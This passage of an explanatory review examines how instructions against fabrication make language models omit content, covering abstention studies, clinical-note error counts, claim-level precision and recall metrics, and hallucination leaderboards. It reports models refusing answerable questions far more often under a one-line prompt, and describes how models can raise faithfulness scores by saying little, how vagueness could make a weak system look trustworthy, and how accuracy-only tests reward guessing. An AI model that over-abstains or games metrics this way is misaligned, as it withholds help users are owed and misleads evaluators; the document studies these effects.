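| Makes the fact vaguer | "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born in the 1890s." | The exact date |
| Copies | A whole sentence from one of the articles | The condensed version the user asked for |

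Refusing to answer leaves out the most, and a small change to the prompt can make a model refuse far more often. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave trivia questions to four small open models, each at three stages of training. The prompt stated a scoring rule that made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. When Moon made the models answer every question, they got between 35% and 61% right. With the added line, they answered only about 9 questions in 100, so they must have given up roughly three-quarters or more of the right answers they could have given.

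In *Dr. No* (2026), an abstention prompt made models that answer questions about images much better at declining unanswerable questions, but their accuracy on answerable ones fell sharply.

Dropping a fact is a smaller loss, but true and false details often share a sentence. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared ways of fixing unsupported claims in finished answers. One claim combined an unsupported date with a detail that the source supported. Deletion removed both, while methods that could also rewrite the claim kept the supported detail. However, those methods left more hallucinations overall, as judged by language models.

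### Being vague instead of wrong

Making a claim vaguer instead of deleting it can preserve some of its information. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, which was wrong by nearly two decades. Goren and colleagues point out that "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been true and still informative.

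Their method, selective abstraction, has the model split its draft into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement, and rate its confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. It keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. For example, if the threshold is 85% and the model is 60% sure that Earhart was born on July 24, 1897, 80% sure of July 1897 and 95% sure of 1897, it would give only the year.

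Goren and colleagues measured what remained by estimating how far each claim narrows down the possibilities. "Born in London", for instance, narrows all people down to those born in one city. They then plotted the error rate against the share of information retained, for five models and two sets of questions. Selective abstraction improved the area under this curve by up to 35.6% compared with deleting uncertain claims, and it also did better than having the model revise its own answer. But it requires several steps and a confidence score for every claim, so the result doesn't show that an instruction such as "be less specific if you are unsure" would work as well.

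Larger models don't seem to fall back on safer, vaguer statements on their own. When *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) offered models a correct general completion and an incorrect specific one, the larger models preferred the specific one and the smaller models preferred the general one.

Lack of space also encourages vagueness when a model summarizes a long document. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes an early pilot study in which GPT-4o and Llama-3 wrote 500-word summaries of 50 detailed medical notes. All 50 of GPT-4o's summaries and 47 of Llama-3's contained generalized information. Incorrect information also appeared in 21 of GPT-4o's summaries and 19 of Llama-3's, so being vague about some details didn't stop the models from being wrong about others. Llama-3's summaries were shorter and made fewer inferences but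 were of lower quality, according to TechTarget.

A vague statement is also harder to prove wrong. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which proposes a similar way to control how specific each claim is, warns that developers could use vagueness to make a weak system look trustworthy.

### Copying instead of condensing

A model can also stay faithful by reusing the source's wording. Iyer and Caragea (2026), in *BLooP*, encouraged this by changing how the model selects tokens, without changing the prompt. A model gives every possible next token a score, L, before converting the scores into probabilities. If the next token and the one before it appear side by side in the source, BLooP adds a bonus, α:

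L′ = L + α.

If the model has just written "good" and the source contains "good example", then "example" gets the bonus. For Llama 3.1 8B, Iyer and Caragea set the bonus, α, to 3. Because the model exponentiates the scores, this multiplies the token's odds relative to any token without a bonus by e³, or about 20.

Human judges compared 50 of Llama's summaries with and without BLooP. They found the BLooP version more faithful in 18% of cases, less faithful in 8% and no different in the rest. If each pair received one verdict, BLooP was more faithful in nine pairs and less faithful in four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judges were almost evenly split on which version was more informative, preferring the BLooP version 48% of the time.

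Llama rephrased less with BLooP, though apparently without conveying less information. Iyer and Caragea looked at words in the reference summaries that don't appear in the original news articles, which indicate where the summary's writer rephrased something. Llama used 4.0% of these words without BLooP and 2.0% with it. For pairs of words, the figure fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

Copying can do more damage when the copied sentence is on a different topic from the claim it replaces. In one repaired answer from the retrieval study, software replaced an unsupported claim about ambiance with a source sentence about the menu. The new sentence was faithful to the source and the answer stayed about the same length, but the answer no longer covered the ambiance.

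### Inventions and omissions in clinical notes

Few experiments with prompts count what a model leaves out as carefully as what it makes up. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted both by hand in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. In 18 experiments, they used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to write notes from the transcripts of 25 primary care consultations, changing the prompt or the workflow as they went.

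Two doctors reviewed each note and its transcript sentence by sentence. They counted a sentence in the note as an invention if the transcript didn't support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was missing from the note. They called either error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The 450 notes contained 191 inventions and 1,712 omissions, or about 0.4 and 3.8 per note. 44% of inventions were major, compared with 17% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that they produced 286 major errors, while inventions produced 84. Counting only inventions would have missed more than three-quarters of the major errors.

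The table shows how the errors changed between some of the experiments, each with 25 notes:

| Experiment | Prompt or workflow | Inventions | Major inventions | Omissions | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Structured prompt | 9 | 4 | 138 | 24 |
| 8 | New template and more demands for detail | Not stated | 1 | 84 | 10 |
| 5 | Facts extracted before writing the note | 54 | 25 | 235 | 47 |
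| 6 | First prompt for JSON output | 4 | Not stated | 191 | 61 |
| 11 | JSON prompt with more demands for detail | 3 | 2 | 54 | 0 |

The prompt in experiment 3 already told the model not to add anything the transcript didn't mention, and to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" where information was missing. It also warned that every decision was "life or death". The prompt in experiment 8 kept the prohibition, dropped the warning, and asked the model to be "highly detailed", preserve quantities, and include important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10. Major inventions fell from 4 to 1, though these numbers are too small to rule out chance.

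Experiments 6 and 11 show a similar pattern. Both prompts limited the model to information in the transcript, but the prompt in Experiment 11 added the demands for detail and stricter rules about headings. Omissions fell by 72%, and the number of inventions hardly changed.

Both prompts in each pair contained an anti-fabrication instruction, so these comparisons don't measure its effect. They do suggest that a developer can keep the instruction and recover much of the missing content by specifying what the note must include. Doing so may sometimes add inventions. Experiment 8 had fewer omissions than the baseline prompt from experiment 1 but slightly more inventions, most of them minor.

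Compared with experiment 3, having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note produced six times as many inventions and 70% more omissions. This differs from Anthropic's advice, which is to have the model extract exact quotations first. Asgari and colleagues' model broke the transcript into concise facts, so it could lose or distort information before it began the note.

Asgari and colleagues kept refining their prompts on the same 25 consultations, so some of the improvement in their best results may not carry over to other consultations. They also tested only one model, which is now very old.

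Hallucinations and omissions may also occur in different parts of a document. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits and omissions in 47%. The hallucinations were most common in the care plan, while most omissions concerned the physical examination or the history of the complaint. A rule that prevents invented plans therefore needn't remove examination findings if the developer applies it only to the plan.

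### A hospital tool that used few of the notes

A newer evaluation found made-up claims and possible omissions in a product that hospitals already use. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues about Epic IP Insights, which summarizes patients' records. The tool produced 706 summaries in a seven-hospital system, each drawing on an average of 5.8% of the available notes. In 671 of those summaries, an automated detector flagged 11.8% of the 40,452 claims as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

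Notes in a hospital record can repeat one another and many may be irrelevant, so the 5.8% figure doesn't mean that the summaries lost 94% of the important information. The hallucination rate depends on a detector whose final validation covered only five summaries, where it agreed with physicians on 97% of the claims. When the tool summarized the same material twice, the two versions had the same meaning only 38% of the time.

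Bodanki and colleagues didn't test different prompts. If the software selects the notes before the model sees them, an instruction to the model can't recover anything from the notes that were left out.

### Does a word limit make a summary more faithful?

A word limit forces a model to leave things out, and developers might hope that it leaves out invented details. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, had models summarize 100 Arabic texts with and without a 50-word limit. Five language models judged whether each summary was accurate. The share of verdicts that rated a summary unfaithful fell from 7.20% to 5.04% with the limit, which the paper describes as an improvement of about 30%.

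All of that improvement came from one judge. Five models wrote summaries both with and without the limit, and each judge gave 500 verdicts in each condition. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 67 summaries unfaithful without the limit and only 11 with it. The other four judges together gave 115 verdicts of "unfaithful" in each condition.

Llama may have detected errors that the others missed. But its verdicts don't show that the summarizing model became more careful, because each verdict covers a whole summary, and a shorter summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

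The experiment also doesn't show how much content the limit removed, because the paper doesn't compare completeness (the share of an article's claims that appear in the summary) with and without the limit. Alotaibi and colleagues suggest that a faithful model can stay informative under the limit, citing a completeness score of 0.798 for ALLaM, an Arabic model. But that is the average score ALLaM gave when it judged every model's summaries. ALLaM's own summaries averaged 0.465, and the average for all the models was 0.357.

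### When caution costs coverage

Reducing inventions doesn't have to increase omissions. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* compared a single model with several cooperating agents on treatment decisions for stroke patients. Using several agents lowered the average hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%. Takano's factual rules for résumés also removed most inventions while keeping 99% of the original claims.

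One possible reason is that invented findings take up space that real ones could fill. If a note has room for ten findings and the model invents two, replacing those two with real findings reduces both kinds of error. Another is that a model may miss a fact in the source and then invent something to fill the gap, so reading the source more accurately would also reduce both. These explanations fit the results, but none of the experiments tracked whether a true fact took the place of an invented one.

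A model that can't tell its inventions from its true claims should lose some of both when it becomes more cautious. Suppose 11.8% of a summary's claims are inventions, the rate the detector measured for the hospital tool, and a cautious model deletes claims at random. It will delete about 7.5 true claims for every invention. A model that could identify every invention would delete no true claims. The number of true claims lost therefore depends on how well the model can check what it has written.

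### Deciding whether the instruction pays

Some loss of content can be worthwhile if it prevents enough harm. Let R be the cost of an invention divided by the cost of an omission. The instruction pays if

R × inventions prevented > omissions added.

For medical summaries, the severity ratings from Asgari and colleagues give a rough value for R. They classed 44% of inventions and 16.7% of omissions as major. If all major errors do equal harm and minor ones do none, R is 44 / 16.7, or about 2.6.

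For a brainstorming list, suppose a charity wants the names of possible funders and will look up each one. An invented name wastes a minute, while finding a real funder that the list omitted takes ten minutes. R is then 0.1. The table shows what happens if the same instruction prevents 10 inventions and adds 15 omissions in each task, counting the cost of one omission as 1:

| | Medical summary | Brainstorming list |
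|---|---|---|
| Cost of one invention (R) | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Saved by preventing 10 inventions | 26 | 1 |
| Lost through 15 omissions | 15 | 15 |
| Net benefit | 11 | −14 |

The instruction is worth using for the medical summary but makes the brainstorming list less useful.

If an instruction works only by removing claims, more than 1 / (1 + R) of the claims it removes have to be inventions for it to do more good than harm. This threshold is 28% for the medical summary and 91% for the brainstorming list. About 12% of the claims in the hospital tool's summaries were inventions, so deleting claims at random would fall well short of 28%. The model would have to pick out inventions more than twice as well as chance.

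An instruction that prevented every invention could still do more harm than good if it caused enough omissions. Asgari and colleagues' notes had about 42 inventions and 380 omissions per 100 notes. At an R of 2.6, eliminating the inventions would do about as much good as avoiding 110 omissions, so a 29% increase in omissions would cancel the benefit.

R also depends on what people do with the text. If the charity published its list without checking it, an invented funder could do far more harm than a missing one. A doctor who reads a note right after the consultation may spot an invented symptom more easily than a missing one, which would lower R. A single invented drug dose could raise R, because some major errors are much worse than others and counting them all equally misses this.

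Putting R in the prompt is unlikely to make the model do this calculation. With the "I abstain" line in place, Moon raised the confidence required for an answer from 50% to 90%, which is equivalent to multiplying the penalty for a wrong answer by nine. The abstention rate should have risen, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points.

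## How should faithfulness be scored so that saying little does not win?

Asgari and colleagues had doctors count omissions by hand. But many automatic scores for long texts count only the errors in what the model wrote, so a model can improve its score by writing less.

### Checking a text claim by claim

A long text can mix true and false statements, so grading all of it as simply right or wrong hides a lot. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a finer method with three steps:

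1. Split the text into atomic claims.
2. Check each claim against a chosen source.
3. Divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

Researchers asked ChatGPT for biographies of 183 people, and human annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia. They found support for 58% of them. ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 claims, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones.

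This score is precision, calculated over claims instead of answers. It excludes biographies the model declined to write (ChatGPT declined 14% of requests) and does not penalize missing facts. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score higher by abstaining often or writing fewer facts.

Suppose three models each write a biography of Amelia Earhart. The shortest answer is "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator", which makes two claims.

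| Answer | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Short paragraph | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Full biography | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The single sentence scores higher than a biography with 17 true facts. If an instruction not to fabricate made a model cut its full biography down to that sentence, the model's score would rise by 15 percentage points.

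### A target number of facts

In 2024, Wei and colleagues proposed a repair as part of a scoring method called SAFE. It sets a target, K, for the number of supported claims in a good answer. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use the same formula. If S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones, then

precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

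F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0.

With K = 20, the full biography has a precision of 17/20 and a recall of 17/20, so its F1@20 is 85%. The single sentence has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 2/20, which gives 2 × 1 × 0.1 / 1.1, or 18%. Other targets give different winners:

| Answer | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 100% | 33% | 18% |
| Short paragraph | 100% | 100% | 67% |
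| Full biography | 92% | 92% | 85% |

The single sentence now wins only if the target K is unreasonably low. But the short paragraph beats the full biography for any K up to 11 and loses from 12 onwards, so the choice of K can decide the result.

F1@K therefore requires knowing how many facts a good answer needs. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines K as the number of supported facts a user wants, which is sensible but hard to find out. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers. If all the models made fewer claims, K would fall too, and the score would hide much of the lost content. A developer who uses F1@K to compare prompts should calculate K once, from answers written without the instruction, and keep it fixed.

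The formula also treats all supported claims as equally useful. A biography could reach the target with details of Earhart's schooling and never mention that she disappeared over the Pacific. The way software splits sentences can also inflate the count. Song and colleagues found that SAFE turned one remark about a museum, Longwood House, into four overlapping claims, including that Longwood House is a place. Their own method extracts only verifiable claims, and human raters preferred its lists in 334 of 360 comparisons.

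*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) replaces the target number with a list of particular facts. The software retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them, and has a language model rate each fact's relevance to the question and importance to the topic. The ratings become weights, and weighted recall is the total weight of the facts in the answer divided by the total weight of the list. If the list contains only Earhart's disappearance, with a weight of 1, and her schooling, with a weight of 0.25, an answer that includes only the disappearance gets 80%, compared with 50% if the facts were weighted equally.

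They tested six models on three sets of questions. Before weighting, precision was higher than recall in 15 of the 18 combinations. However, the scores are too low to trust. For biographies of the same 183 people, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 13%, while human annotators had found 58% for the older ChatGPT. GPT-4o mini is unlikely to be that much worse. Many of its true claims were probably missing from the retrieved documents, and the documents neither supported nor contradicted most of the models' failed claims. The lists of facts came from the same documents, so a poor search distorts recall as well.

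### Formula 1 races

Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, avoided the search problem by choosing a subject where software can list the relevant facts. Formula 1 publishes detailed timing data, and Santillana used fixed rules to work out from it when each driver stopped for new tires, which tires they used and where they finished. The benchmark has 7,253 instances from 157 races, in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

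Each instance gives a model some of the data and asks it to explain a decision. One such decision is the undercut, in which a driver changes tires before a rival to gain time on fresh ones. The list of facts for an undercut contains the lap on which each driver stopped, the move and its outcome, and the time gained. The standard prompt did not specify a length. It told models to use only the data, so every result comes from a model that already had a mild instruction not to fabricate.

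A language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and software checked them against the data. Precision is the share of claims that the data supported, and recall is the share of the listed facts that the model stated correctly. The main comparison used a sample of 207 instances. These are the results in Portuguese:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
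| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

Grok had the highest precision but covered only 46% of the facts and had the lowest F1. Santillana makes this reversal the main example, although Grok led GPT-5.5 by only 0.001 on precision and trailed Gemini by only 0.009 on F1. Claude is a much better example because it had the lowest precision and by far the highest F1.

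F1 still doesn't show which explanation a reader would prefer. By these averages, Claude made about 5.7 more supported claims per explanation than Grok and about 1.7 more unsupported ones. Grok's caution is worthwhile if an unsupported claim does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a supported one does good.

Precision and F1 agreed better in English, where Claude and Grok were the top two on both, but DeepSeek ranked last on precision and third on F1. The English results for Grok and DeepSeek leave out 71 instances, about a third of the sample, because a content filter on their hosting service blocked the inputs.

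Santillana repeated the test with weather forecasts, using 150 public records in each language. In English, DeepSeek was again the least precise, but it covered 85% of the facts, while the other four models covered about half. In Portuguese, it was the least precise and the least complete. A model with low precision can therefore be one that covers unusually many facts or one that does worse on both measures.

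### The prompt that asked for everything

Models might leave out facts simply because nobody asked for them. To test this, Santillana gave five of the models a second English prompt, which asked for every fact the data could support:

| Model | Precision, standard | Precision, cover everything | Recall, standard | Recall, cover everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
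| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. Santillana concludes that the prompt didn't cause the missing facts, and writes that the extra verbosity lowered precision without adding the important ones. But in the table, precision rose in four models and stayed the same in Grok. The paper also gives no claim counts for the second prompt, so there is no evidence that the explanations got longer.

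A request for more facts cut Grok's recall by two-thirds, which is strange. Grok and DeepSeek had the two largest falls, and both ran on the service that had blocked English inputs. Without them, mean recall rises slightly, from 0.47 to 0.50. Santillana also reports that, elsewhere in the project, the software could record zero for an explanation when the claim extractor hit usage limits. This lowered coverage and reversed a ranking until Santillana rescored the texts. Either blocked inputs or failed extractions could produce very low recall with normal precision if the precision average skipped the empty results. The paper doesn't report that either problem affected this test, but the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

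It also conflicts with the clinical notes, where more demands for detail were associated with far fewer omissions. The prompt test supports measuring recall more strongly than it supports any claim about wording. Anyone looking only at precision would have concluded that the second prompt was a small improvement.

### How far a complete list can go

No person has checked Santillana's scores. A second claim extractor, from a different family of models, ranked the models identically, and its scores for individual explanations correlated at 0.82 with the first extractor's, so software can extract the claims consistently. The scores correlated less strongly, at 0.55, with GPT-5.5's overall judgments of 120 explanations. Neither comparison can show that the listed facts are the ones a racing fan would want.

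The checker also misses some inventions because it only recognizes certain types of claim, such as pit laps and finishing positions. In one case, the data recorded that a driver had protected a teammate but didn't include the teammate's name. The model named the teammate as Verstappen and added that the move had affected the title fight, and its output still got a perfect precision score.

Complete lists should also work for other tasks where the model must convey everything it receives, such as turning test results into a letter. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) does this by setting K to the number of claims in the input. Takano's check on how many résumé claims survived a rewrite is similar. A summary is harder to score because it should leave out most of its source, and somebody must first decide which facts matter. For an open question such as "Who was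 Amelia Earhart?", nobody can list every fact that a good answer might include.

### Summaries of conversations

Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026), in *SAUCE*, deal with the problem by listing only the most important facts. They had GPT-4o write 200-word summaries of informal phone calls, then reported two scores instead of combining them:

- Faithfulness is the share of facts in the summary that the conversation supports.
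- Coverage is the share of important facts in the conversation that appear in the summary.

GPT-4o extracted the facts for both scores, and a smaller model judged whether one text supported the other. For coverage, GPT-4o listed the 20 most important facts in the call. Its choices varied, so the researchers had it make the list five times and combined the results, giving more weight to facts it chose repeatedly.

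GPT-4o summarized calls in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian. When it worked from error-filled machine transcripts and translations instead of accurate ones, coverage fell by almost half, but faithfulness stayed above 90%. Sung and colleagues found that its summaries had become more generic. Measuring faithfulness alone would have missed most of the decline in quality.

The steady faithfulness score may also hide some damage. On a separate set of statements about phone calls, the smaller model accepted 92% of the supported statements but also 60% of the unsupported ones when it searched whole conversations. At those rates, a summary with 93% of its facts supported would score 90%, and one with only 70% supported would still score 83%. People also found these statements hard and all agreed on only half of them, so the judge may do better on ordinary facts.

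### Trustworthy coverage for research agents

A research agent, which searches for sources and writes a report with citations, can go wrong by citing good papers for claims they don't support or by citing the wrong papers. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, scores both faults with a measure called trustworthy coverage:

trustworthy coverage = faithfulness × citation recall.

Faithfulness here is the share of cited claims that the cited source supports. To measure citation recall, Chaganti turned 63 real papers into research questions and counted how many of each paper's own references the agent cited. The agent used a small Qwen model that runs on a laptop. With 400 characters of text from each source, it scored:

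| Sources supplied | Faithfulness | Citation recall | Trustworthy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers found by search | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.179 |
| The original paper's references | 0.367 | 0.625 | 0.225 |

The agent was more faithful with the papers it had found itself, but it cited fewer of the right ones, so its combined score was lower. Chaganti also tried repairing finished reports, for example by removing unsupported claims. The repairs raised faithfulness but left trustworthy coverage near 0.19, because the reports lost good citations along with bad ones.

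An agent could raise its faithfulness score by keeping a doubtful claim and deleting the citation, because faithfulness ignores sentences without citations. Between 51% and 64% of the sentences in the main experiment had no citation. Citation recall counts papers instead of facts, so an agent gets the same credit for a paper whether it reports the main finding or a minor detail.

### How reliable are the judges?

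All of these scores need a person or a model to decide whether a source supports a claim. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, tested automatic judges on 370 summaries of political articles. They built the summaries from known numbers of correct and incorrect points, so they knew the true coverage and faithfulness of each one.

Ratings from Mistral 7B, a small language model, had a correlation of 0.71 with the true scores for both qualities. But when two summaries of the same article differed in faithfulness, its ratings identified the more faithful one only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. AlignScore, a model built to check factual consistency, did so 77% of the time. Anyone testing an instruction has to compare two versions of the same text in this way, so a judge's overall correlation can be a poor guide to its usefulness.

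Human labels have a different weakness, because annotators who give one label to a whole summary may forgive an error if most of the sentences are right. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested this by having five open models judge each sentence separately in four well-known datasets. It then compared the human labels with two predictions, one based on the strict rule and one on the average of the sentence judgments. The average matched the human labels better for all five models on two datasets, and for three of the five on the other two.

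Mistakes by the models could also produce this pattern, because the strict rule magnifies them. A judge that is wrong about 10% of sentences would flag at least one sentence in 57% of faithful eight-sentence summaries. Zhang and colleagues checked the models against human judgments of 492 sentences and calculated that the models' errors were too few to explain the pattern. They also looked at 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had labeled faithful. On review, 61 of them were unsupported.

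An automatic judge that agrees closely with whole-summary labels may therefore overlook isolated made-up details. Asking people about one claim at a time should help. In Song and colleagues' study, three annotators checked 50 individual claims against search results and all agreed on 82% of them. But in a larger set of 320 claims, the search results were inconclusive for 42% and contradicted only 3%. Counting every inconclusive claim as unsupported will lower a model's score for true statements that are hard to look up.

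### How leaderboards treat evasive answers

FACTS Grounding is a leaderboard for answers based on a supplied document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 1,719 requests, each with an instruction to use only the document. An answer counts as accurate only if the judges find support for every claim that needs it. This rule favors short answers. If each claim has an independent 98% chance of being supported, an answer with five claims passes about 90% of the time and one with 30 claims passes about 55% of the time.

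To keep models from scoring well by saying little, the judges also decide whether each answer properly addresses the request, and they count it as inaccurate if it doesn't. In one example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell, and an answer that says only that it "faced challenges in Q3" fails, even though it is true. This filter lowered the models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

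The small effect could mean that few answers were evasive, or that the filter missed many of them. The filter rejected an answer only if all three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) agreed. In a test on 450 answers, GPT-4o apparently missed 81% of the ones that should have failed, so the three together would have missed at least as many. Jacovi and colleagues intended the filter to remove only the worst answers. A vague answer that gives one or two real reasons would probably pass.

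The second version keeps the filter but has new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) compares their verdicts on factual support with human ratings of 320 answers. The published percentages work out as follows:

| Judge | Unsupported answers caught, of 68 | Supported answers wrongly rejected, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

GPT-5 caught more of the unsupported answers but also rejected more of the good ones. Some of those rejections may have been correct, if the human raters were as forgiving as the annotators in *Averaging Bias*. The leaderboard averages the two judges' scores, partly because models tend to rate their own output higher than other models' answers, by about 3% in the first version.

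Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when summarizing a set of more than 7,700 articles. Its prompt restricts the model to the passage, includes the instruction "Do not infer", and supplies a sentence for refusing if the text is unusable. A detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. When the company launched this version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate among the leading models, at 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%.

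Refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate, but Vectara publishes the share of articles that each model summarized, and its chart of the best models included only those that summarized at least 95%. This reduces the advantage of refusing but doesn't remove it. If a model that hallucinates in 10 of 100 summaries refused five of those 10 articles, its rate would fall from 10% to 5.3%, and its 95% answer rate would still meet the chart's cutoff.

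A model can gain more by writing very short summaries, since the prompt sets a maximum length of 20% of the article but no minimum. Vectara lists each model's average summary length, so readers could spot a model that always wrote one sentence. But length is a poor measure of coverage, because a long summary can be full of minor details. Neither leaderboard measures how many of a document's important facts an answer includes, so a model that reports two of ten can rank above one that reports all ten and makes a single mistake.

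## Why do models guess by default, and can training replace the instruction?

In 2024, Goldberg asked why developers don't train models to fabricate less by default, if they can do so when asked. Goldberg guessed that constant caution has side effects that model trainers and product managers want to avoid, and invited anyone who knew what these were to share them.

The best-known explanation comes from Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, produces some errors even if the text contains none. Later training, they say, does not remove these errors because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance.

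"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an instruction that didn't work. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and added, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, the model gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

### Errors that start in pretraining

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can't infer a person's birthday from other facts. A model that has never seen the date can only guess or abstain.

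Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks: writing valid text and recognizing it. Any language model can do the second task, because it gives every possible text a probability. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. The model labels a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong texts. The test for this classifier is an equal mix of real valid texts and randomly chosen wrong ones. They prove that

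error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the cutoff and the share of real text above it. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

Suppose a model has to state one person's birthday, which it has never seen. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364. The classifier rejects every date, including the right one, so it is wrong on half of the test. Since δ is zero here, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

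The number of errors like this depends on how many facts are rare in the training text. Alan Turing found that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Adding examples of people saying "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove this minimum.

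The result applies only to calibrated models, so it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated, since it would say "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text, but developers can train a model to say it that often after pretraining.

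### Why guessing pays on tests

Developers use test scores to choose data, training methods and finished models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's chance of being right is q, its expected scores are:

Guess: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

Say "I don't know": 0

Guessing is therefore better whenever q is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

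OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the document on testing and safety that it published with the model, shows how much a single accuracy score can hide. Kalai and colleagues quote its results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini across all questions, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. When it answers, it is right 24% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. The newer model is the better choice if a wrong answer does even 5% as much harm as a right one does good.

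Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether evaluating models by accuracy would also discourage developers from adopting a fix. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. Each model then compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

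These results show that the usual scoring favors guessing, but not that it caused the guessing. Testing whether it did would require training the same model under two scoring rules. GPT-5-thinking-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it abstains on half the questions, despite the effect on its accuracy.

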